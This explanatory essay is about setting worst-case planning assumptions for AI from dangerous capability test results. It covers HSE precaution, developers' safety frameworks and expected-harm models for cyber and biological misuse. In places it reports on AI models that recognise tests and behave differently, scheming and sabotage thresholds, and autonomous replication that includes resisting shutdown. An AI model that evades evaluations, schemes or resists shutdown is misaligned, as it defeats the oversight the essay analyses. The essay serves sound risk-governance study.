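# Using Dangerous Capability Test Results to Set Worst-Case Assumptions for AI

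## What does it mean to let test results set the worst case?

Regulators usually choose safeguards by estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Nobody can yet do this with much confidence for the most capable AI models. There is no series of past AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a rate, and the calculation also breaks down in principle. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that applies ideas from safety engineering to AI, points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm looks infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so the result can't help a regulator choose safeguards.

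The regulator still has to choose safeguards. One option is to do so without an estimate, by describing a bad outcome that could really happen and picking the safeguards that would be right if it did. That outcome is a worst-case assumption, the most harmful outcome that a decision-maker agrees to plan for when the risk cannot be estimated. If the assumed outcome is too mild, the safeguards will fail when people need them, but if it is the worst thing anyone can imagine, no model would ever be fit for release.

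One proposal is to use an AI model's results on dangerous capability evaluations to determine how bad a scenario its overseers must plan for. These evaluations, which developers and government bodies already run, test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.

The proposal has no single author. Its parts come from AI developers' safety frameworks, papers on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and government practice. A text from British workplace safety regulation, written without AI in mind, states particularly clearly the idea of planning around a scenario instead of an estimate.

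### How HSE handles what it cannot estimate

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates harm from work activities in Great Britain. HSE says its remit runs from agriculture to fires on offshore oil platforms and the release of a hazardous pathogen from a laboratory. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the regulator reaches its decisions, and paragraphs 86 to 94 deal with gaps in the science. The document has not been retired. In June 2025, HSE was moving its central framework onto web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

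HSE distinguishes ignorance, which is being unaware of a factor that matters, from uncertainty, which is knowing the factors but being unable to describe precisely how likely the harm is or what it would consist of. To guard against ignorance, HSE involves many disciplines and interested parties, and shares its thinking early with people who may see things differently. To deal with uncertainty, analysts can put confidence limits on sparse data. When a process could be modelled in many ways, as in HSE's example of a crack growing in the wall of a pressure vessel, they can test rival models against each other. Sometimes this isn't possible, and they have to rely on expert judgement.

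AI presents both problems. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk analysis, observes that many of the potential harms have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined, which is ignorance in HSE's sense. Capability tests do little to reduce this ignorance, because someone has to think of a harm before anyone can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a language model that has also learned from genomic data and might spot biological threats that humans miss. A worst case based on test results therefore helps with uncertainty but does little about ignorance.

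HSE does not reach for precaution every time the data are thin. It invokes the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive action, when two conditions hold together:

- There is good reason, from empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote.
- What is known about consequences and likelihood is so uncertain that assessors cannot evaluate the outcomes with enough confidence to carry on with an ordinary risk assessment.

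A "good reason" can be a resemblance to something already known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would occur, peer reviewed where necessary. In a 2020 guidance note, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which examines the evidence behind British regulatory proposals, ranks direct evidence of the harm first, then evidence from analogous cases, then theory. The RPC also warns that "a weak evidence base alone is not enough". A department must show that it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk properly before it is too late to intervene. This matters for AI because it is easy to assume that a risk must be planned for simply because it cannot be disproved.

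Once both conditions hold, HSE still carries out a risk assessment, but it uses assumptions about consequences and likelihood instead of estimates. Officials construct credible scenarios, which are reasoned accounts of how the hazard could cause harm. The less they know, the harsher the scenario they may choose, from a "most likely" worst case to the "worst case possible".

HSE gives the example of a chemical that scientists suspect of causing cancer. The regulator assumes that exposure will cause cancer, which leads to very stringent controls. This treats an unknown probability as a certainty, but ordinary analysis can still address who is exposed, how much, and what a given control would achieve. HSE concedes that such an assessment is narrower than a full one, but thinks the loss may not be serious if the scenarios reflect what could happen in reality.

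*The Precautionary Principle* (2002), a companion paper from the government's Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), presents the same idea as a chart. Uncertainty about consequences increases from left to right, and uncertainty about likelihood increases from top to bottom. Conventional risk assessment is in the top left corner. Towards the right, officials have to assume what the consequences would be, and towards the bottom, they assume that the harm will happen. ILGRA adds that favouring precaution usually means giving more weight to consequences than to likelihood, above all when the consequences are irreversible. Proportionality is supposed to limit how far officials go in this direction.

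HSE also has a rule directly relevant to testing, which is that it does not take "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk". But it accepts that if appropriate and thorough efforts persistently find no evidence of a risk, this may indicate that the risk is absent. ILGRA is slightly firmer, saying that officials should take it into account when thorough research still finds nothing.

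### The AI version changes the dial

The proposal for AI keeps HSE's range of scenarios, but decision-makers choose a point on it based on the model's measured capability instead of the degree of uncertainty. A model that does badly on tests of weapons-related skill gets a scenario near the "most likely" end, and one that does very well gets a scenario near "worst case possible".

The two approaches will often agree, since a good test both shows what the model can do and reduces the uncertainty. They disagree when the test is poor. Suppose testers spend two days on a model, find nothing and stop. The regulator is almost as uncertain as before, so on HSE's reasoning it should stay close to the worst possible case, whereas a regulator who looked only at the score would move to a mild one.

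AI developers' safety frameworks already contain most of what this approach needs. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists capability thresholds that would call for heightened mitigations. Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers a catastrophic outcome only if the company can identify a causal pathway to it and can simulate a threat scenario along that pathway. This is close to HSE's "plausible causal hypothesis", except that the hypothesis must also be testable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

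### The vocabulary of testing

Imagine a town that worries about the bicycles at its railway station because a local shop is about to sell a cheap battery-powered cutter. The town's threat model is its description of who could do harm with the cutter, by what steps and with what result. In this one, an unskilled passing thief cuts a lock and rides away before anyone notices. To find out whether this is realistic, the town clamps a lock in a vice and times the cut instead of staging a theft. Cutting the clamped lock is a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in for the dangerous one. The whole exercise is a dangerous capability evaluation.

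If the town decides in advance to hire a guard if the cutter can get through a lock in under a minute, it has set a capability threshold, a specified level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Uplift is how many more locks an unskilled person can open with the cutter than with the hacksaw already in the shed. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the cutter's best performance, with a full battery, a fresh blade and someone who has practised using it.

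Tests of AI models have the same parts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a dangerous capability evaluation as an attempt to assess, from a system's performance on proxy tasks, whether it is approaching or has passed a threshold that makes severe harm possible. These thresholds are harder to define than a one-minute cut. The paper's example is a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. Someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling such questions while designing the test, because a dispute then does far less damage than one over the results.

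An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model against a baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI. Elicitation, which covers prompting, giving the model tools, and further training, can greatly change a test result. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws called buffer overflows. With better supporting software in a later project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several tries. A regulator who had set a worst case from the 5% figure would have been planning around the limits of the testers' software. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes more generally that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

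### Ability, tendency and harm

An AI model has inclinations in the practical sense that it refuses some requests, complies with others and sometimes takes steps nobody asked for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which measure a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. The distinction matters a great deal when the concern is that the model will act on its own, but less when a malicious user supplies the intent and can get round the model's refusals.

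A model can have a dangerous capability, or a tendency to use it, without causing harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that completing a task in a test reveals little about when a system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the feared consequences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that capability assessments cannot express risk on their own, and that there is little guidance on how to feed their results into a wider risk model. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers examine a model's propensities and the circumstances of its use as well as its capabilities.

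In a worst case based on capability tests, the tests provide evidence only about what the model can do. The number of people who will try to misuse it, their persistence, and the strength of the defences they meet are all assumed. Similarly, laboratory results can raise suspicion about a chemical, but it is the regulator who decides to treat every exposure as harmful.

### Raising the worst case and capping it

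Letting test results set the worst case combines two rules. The first is that a positive result raises the assumed worst case, so if the model shows a dangerous ability, its overseers must plan for somebody using that ability. The second is that a negative result caps the assumed worst case, so if the model fails the test, its overseers may leave scenarios that depend on the ability out of the plan. People who accept the first rule often adopt the second without noticing that it needs much stronger evidence.

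It is easier to justify raising the worst-case assumption with test results than lowering it, because a single genuine success shows that the model has the ability. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound, and conclude that security measures must at minimum guard against what the model has demonstrated, and must go further by an uncertain amount. A success can still mislead, because a proxy task may be easier than the real one. But HSE's first condition requires only good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and a clear success on a well-chosen task will often provide it. If the regulator has overreacted, the result is unnecessary safeguards and delayed benefits. These losses matter, but officials can correct the error later, and ILGRA expects them to revisit precautionary decisions when better information arrives.

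Using test results to cap the worst case requires evidence about everything the testers did not try. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the full claim, that the system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". No number of failed attempts can establish that. If a model fails a task in all 100 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to the same task under the same conditions. It does not account for the better tools, further training or more patient users that may come after release. If the cap is wrong, there will also be no safeguards against the harm it ruled out.

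*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm possible.

AI also poses a problem that HSE's chemicals did not, because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound on capability unless the model cooperates, because a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a related objection from external reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case. Drawing on experience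 in safety-critical industries, they argued that behavioural tests of a system whose internal workings nobody can inspect cannot on their own give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment needs. The reviewers were deliberately building the case against the developer's argument, but their point does not depend on that role.

A negative result still has some value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists. Some caps are also easier to justify than others. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. This may be feasible against amateurs, particularly if the testers can use a version without safety training and the attackers cannot steal the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations achieve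 this. Testers might one day collect the evidence needed for a narrow cap on what an unskilled person could do with a well-guarded model, though it is debatable whether HSE's wording would let a regulator rely on such a cap.

Many real results fall between a clear success and a convincing failure, so someone has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies treated the models roughly as HSE treats a suspected carcinogen. An inconclusive test was enough to raise the worst case because there was already a plausible account of how the harm could happen. Under ILGRA's approach, invoking the precautionary principle likewise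 shifts the burden of proof towards whoever creates the hazard, who should at least supply the information needed for the decision.

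## How is a test score turned into an estimate of harm?

An analyst starts with a threat model, such as one for cyberattacks on hospitals or banks, and looks for the step that now stops most attackers. Testers build a proxy task for that step, such as a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and score the AI model on it. If the model solves 30, someone judges from that score whether it has the capability. Planners then assume a scenario in which somebody uses the capability, and estimate the harm. Each stage depends on an assumption that the test cannot check.

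*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an early, detailed version of the chain for cyber-attacks. A developer could use the template to argue that its model is too weak to create unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. The template breaks this claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. It puts each assumption next to the step that needs it, as a "side-claim", and lists "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail.

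### From threat model to score

A threat model in the template combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. No developer can examine every combination, so Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks. They reason that if a model can't enable those, it probably can't enable harder ones. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI, which may not be true, because a model can be good at some hard tasks and bad at simpler ones. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that anyone can list the threat models for wholly new kinds of attack in advance, so they rely on the developer to watch for such attacks after release and revise the safety case.

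The next task is to find which step limits the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with missing rungs. AI can supply some of the missing resources, such as working code or laboratory advice, but an attacker who also lacks materials still can't carry out the attack.

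The hardest step of an attack deserves most of the testing because AI help there can raise the overall success rate the most. In a hypothetical example, 80% of attackers complete planning and 2% of those complete production, so 1.6% succeed overall. An AI model that guaranteed success in planning would raise the overall rate only to 2%, while one that raised the production rate from 2% to 10% would raise it to 8%. This assumes that analysts have correctly identified the hardest step and that attackers can't avoid it.

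Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises as the proxy task. In these exercises, contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Goemans and colleagues then replace the claim about real attacks with a claim about the exercises, assuming that the exercises represent real conditions. They expect developers to support this assumption with expert opinion or experiments on human performance.

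Anyone who uses protocol writing as a proxy for laboratory success can badly overestimate how much an AI model helps. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people tried multi-stage laboratory work, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed it.

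The score also has to reflect the model's full ability, which depends on elicitation, and it has to be in units that relate to harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. It measured hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation, and how usable the answers were once a model complied, but it does not combine these into one number because the units differ. Its automated judge also scored models roughly 18 to 24 points higher out of 100 than human experts did, so *FUSE* uses the judge's scores only to rank models. Such a ranking can show that one model is more dangerous than another, but not how dangerous either is.

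### From score to scenario

To decide whether a score rules a capability in or out, Goemans and colleagues compare the model with people. If the threat model is that AI could raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer must show that a non-expert using the AI can't do the proxy tasks as well as an apprentice. This assumes that an apprentice's score on those tasks is a fair guide to what an apprentice could do in a real attack, and that the testers tried hard enough for a low score to be evidence that the model lacks the capability.

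If the capability is ruled in, planners assume that somebody uses it, and make their own assumptions about the attackers and defences. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative standard, "no unacceptable cyber risk", rather than estimating the resulting harm in numbers, because tying evaluation results to a numerical limit would imply "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

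*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends first setting a risk threshold, which states how much risk is too much. For example, a regulator might say that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The next steps are to model how capabilities could lead to harm and then identify the capabilities that would push the risk over the limit. These become the capability thresholds.

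Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a strict rule. Companies have little data from past incidents, and governments hold much of the available information about malicious actors. A company that must stay under a numerical limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Capability tests are less uncertain, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on these tests when deciding whether to release a model.

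They also say that companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely it was to. This can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may not get access to the model and society may improve its defences. The same criticism applies to worst-case planning in general.

Both papers were early statements of the method, and later work has tried to supply the missing numbers. At the end of 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found that researchers still often developed scenarios and estimates separately. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has combined the two in a series of papers on cyber-attacks. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues used the SaferAI approach in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to put different companies' thresholds on a common scale.

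### The arithmetic of expected harm

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as that scale. For each type of attack:

**Expected harm = N × P × h**

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. To find what AI adds, they subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, then sum over all types of attack:

**Added harm = sum of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)**

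An attack usually has several stages, and the attacker must get through all of them. The chance of success is therefore a product:

**P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ**

Each p is the chance of passing a stage for attackers who have passed all the earlier ones. Some stages can be passed by more than one route. If an attacker can get into a network by phishing, with chance a, or through a software flaw, with chance b, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Leaving out a route makes the estimate too low.

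The last equation deals with how the developer releases the model:

**Harm under release condition r = sᵣ × harm under public access**

The multiplier s is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's online service. It is smaller if the developer restricts access, and can be larger than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

All figures in this example are invented. Criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million, so expected harm is $100 million a year. A new AI model raises the success rate to 3%, and nothing else changes. Expected harm is now $300 million a year, so the model has added $200 million a year.

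Because the formula is a product, doubling any one of the three inputs in the "with AI" case raises the added harm by the same amount, from $200 million to $500 million. The input that analysts know least about therefore matters most. If good tests narrow the new success rate to between 2% and 4%, the added harm is between $100 million and $300 million. But if the cost per success could be anything from $1 million to $1 billion, the added harm at a 3% success rate ranges from $20 million to $20 billion, and better capability tests would barely narrow that range.

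Koessler and colleagues say the increase over the baseline should be expressed in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also say it is unclear whether the baseline should include AI models already on the market. If it does, each company can excuse a risky release by pointing to its competitors' releases.

### Asking experts what a score means

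A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, measures only the success rate on exercises. The formula requires the success rate for real attacks, so SaferAI asks experts to estimate it from the benchmark result.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop in which experts used benchmark tasks to estimate risk. The workshop used five capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. The experts were asked to assume that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating working malware. For each task, they estimated the group's chance if it had an AI model and that task was the hardest the model could solve.

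The experts put criminals' chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Anterola and colleagues later rejected Cybench as an indicator because the top score had reached about 93%. If the workshop's conversion is right, criminals with full access to such a model already have roughly a 40–65% chance of success.

There are good reasons to doubt the conversion. Only seven experts completed the exercise, and the researchers dropped two for misreading the question. The other five worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the tasks showed. One group thought many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard technical problems. The other thought real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle. On the fourth task, final estimates in the first group ranged from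 55% to 60%, while both estimates in the second were 33%. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements are meaningful, and that building more puzzles of the same kind won't help.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expanded the exercise into a method for modeling a whole attack. It splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Experts consider about five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. For each level, they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss and revise their answers. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and runs them through the model of the attack,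 producing a range of possible harms instead of a single figure.

One attack model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field, so the researchers also tried using AI models to simulate experts. They tested at least one human reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of cyber-attack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of these types. For seven of the nine types, the estimated risk was higher with the AI models of the time than without them. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. The simulated experts predicted less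 total harm than the humans did, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The paper advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

### A dollar figure for cyber-attacks

Anterola and colleagues nevertheless calculate a total to illustrate their equations. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, which comes to $100 billion.

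They then estimate what Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add if anyone could use it. For the same ransomware attacks, they assume 10% more attempts. They take a success rate of 60% from a government test in which the model completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 tries. That gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. It changes greatly with the release condition:

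| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public online access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with a $1 billion benchmark from a California law. To bring the estimated harm below that benchmark, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The comparison is loose, because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The exposure multipliers are the paper's own assumptions, and the paper states that only an audit could show whether real safeguards perform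 that well.

The test result has little effect on the total. If the model had failed all ten tries at the simulated attack, the total would still have been about $49.9 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other crimes that need little skill, where the growth in attempts is assumed. A regulator who used the total to set a worst case would be relying mostly on those assumptions rather than on the model's measured ability.

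The part of the total that does depend on the test is also uncertain. Multiplying the stage probabilities from the SaferAI work gives a success rate of 8.4% for the same kind of attack, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulation, and the discrepancy is left unresolved. Using the lower figure would cut this part from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The estimate leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders, which makes the total too high. It also counts only extra attempts, which makes the total too low. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm from those attacks would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The paper makes a strong claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion even if cybercrime costs the world just $100 billion a year. This conclusion can hold even if the inputs contain large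 errors.

Under their proposed rule, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate clearly above zero with a fixed computing budget. The dollar estimate of harm explains why this capability matters but is not used in the rule, which relies on the test result, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended.

### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence for a numerical estimate. For cyber-attacks, all three terms of the formula can be partly checked against crime reports and simulated networks. In biology, there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks. Nobody has observed how often attackers complete every stage from planning to release, and the casualties per attack are hypothetical. Experts can still estimate a probability for each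 stage, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

The tests also cover the wrong stages. Models now score close to the maximum on questions about planning, but there are few accepted tests for turning an agent into a usable weapon or releasing it. Physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill still stop people at those stages, so they matter most to the product. No biological test is at once accepted across companies, hard enough to separate current models, and broad enough to cover the whole chain. The paper could only describe the threshold it would set if someone collected the missing expert estimates.

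### How an average can hide the worst case

Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, while a worst-case assumption is about one bad outcome. A model that causes $200 million of damage every year has the same expected harm as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion. Better fraud prevention is a suitable response to the steady losses, but preparing for the rare disaster requires something closer to civil defence.

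A severe but unlikely scenario can almost disappear in an average. In the invented example above, the AI model added $200 million a year in expected harm. Suppose it also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $100 billion. This raises the expected harm by only $10 million, to $210 million, and an official might easily dismiss the difference as negligible.

The most severe of the ten types of attack in the cyber calculation, the compromise of a whole country's systems, adds almost nothing to the total. Each success would cause $10 billion in harm, but Anterola and colleagues assume that the model adds very few such attempts and that one in a thousand of them works. The added harm is about $2.4 million a year, which appears in their table as $0.00 billion. They may be right that the model offers little help to attackers at that level, but this is an assumption. If the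 true success rate were ten times higher, the total would still be about $67.9 billion, so readers could not detect the error from the total.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method. Their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not the full spread, so the method probably underestimates risk when a few rare events cause most of the harm. The method also favours types of attack that have been common in the past. They recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

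Some regulators deal with this by setting stricter limits for larger accidents. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule under which the acceptable probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, a limit that kept average yearly deaths the same would be 1 in 10 million, but the Dutch limit is 1 in a billion. This rule gives proper weight to disasters, but it requires a probability, which AI regulators usually lack.

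HSE's approach to a suspected carcinogen avoids the problem by assuming that the harm will occur. If planners likewise assume that an attack succeeds, they don't need values for N or P in the formula, only for the harm the attack would cause. The capability test then helps them decide which attacks are credible enough to assume, by showing whether a model could get attackers past the step that now stops them. The test does not measure the harm per success, so planners have to get that figure from epidemiology, engineering or the records of past attacks.

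## How do developers' safety frameworks decide which harms to plan for?

An AI developer's safety framework is a public document describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then apply. Most of these capability thresholds include a short threat model, so together they amount to a list of the worst cases the company has agreed to plan for.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

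| Threshold | Assumed actor | Capability | Assumed severity | Anthropic's own planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | "ASL-3" protections against misuse and theft |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
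| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system itself | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe, with no way back | A published account of the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research and development | Users, company insiders, states or the AI itself | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Threats to international security and the balance of power | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

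ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a package of safeguards that Anthropic already uses. It includes separate models, called classifiers, that screen for dangerous requests and answers, as well as exemptions for trusted users.

The comparison to COVID-19, which killed millions of people, comes from a footnote and is the most concrete measure of harm in the table. Anthropic also describes the people who might cause such a disaster. They have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but they lack expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. A model crosses the threshold if it can supply that expertise at every step from designing the agent to releasing it.

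OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a new one.

| Threshold | Assumed actor | Capability | Assumed severity | Safeguard |
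|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | More frequent terrorism with known agents | Strong security, and protection against misuse before release |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model connected to laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or production without human help | Millions of deaths | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
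| Cybersecurity, High | Malicious users, or the model itself | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Existing kinds of attack on a much larger scale | Strong security, and protection against misuse and misalignment |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | A single attacker, or the model itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Catastrophe through military, industrial or OpenAI systems | Halt, as above |
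| AI self-improvement, High | The model, working inside OpenAI | Worth as much as a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher | AI progress may begin to accelerate | Strong security |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | The model, working inside OpenAI | Fully automates AI research | Progress too fast for oversight, with a risk to human control | Halt, as above |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version, from September 2025, covers similar harms and adds harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. For weapons, Google DeepMind assumes an actor with low to medium resources and asks whether the model's help would produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. The SaferAI formula also uses additional expected harm, but Google DeepMind judges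 it from chosen scenarios instead of calculating a total.

Anthropic and OpenAI both compare the help a model gives with weapons to a baseline from a past year. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its novice threshold. Without a fixed date, a company could approve a long series of models because each was only slightly more helpful than the last.

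The frameworks are less strict about safeguards. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic also allows arguments from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already make possible. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

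### Harms that companies cannot yet measure

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm meets OpenAI's definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without advanced AI.
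- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could be done to stop it.

The first and third criteria resemble HSE's test for precaution, which requires good reason to believe that serious harm might occur. HSE has no equivalent of the second. It treats being unable to measure a serious risk as part of the case for assuming the worst, whereas OpenAI leaves risks it can't measure off its main list.

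For example, OpenAI defines autonomous replication as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, pay for its own operations and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. OpenAI considers the threat models too immature for a tracked category, so it has made replication a "research category", meaning it studies the danger and tries to develop tests. Most research categories come with some protective step, but the only response listed for replication is to make it a tracked category. Until that happens, the framework specifies no safeguard against it.

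OpenAI also puts nuclear weapons in a research category, although a nuclear explosion would easily meet its definition of severe harm. It gives two reasons. The first is that builders need fissile material and specialised equipment that a chatbot can't supply. The second is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Only the first is a good reason to assume a milder worst case, because the second shows only that OpenAI is badly placed to judge the danger.

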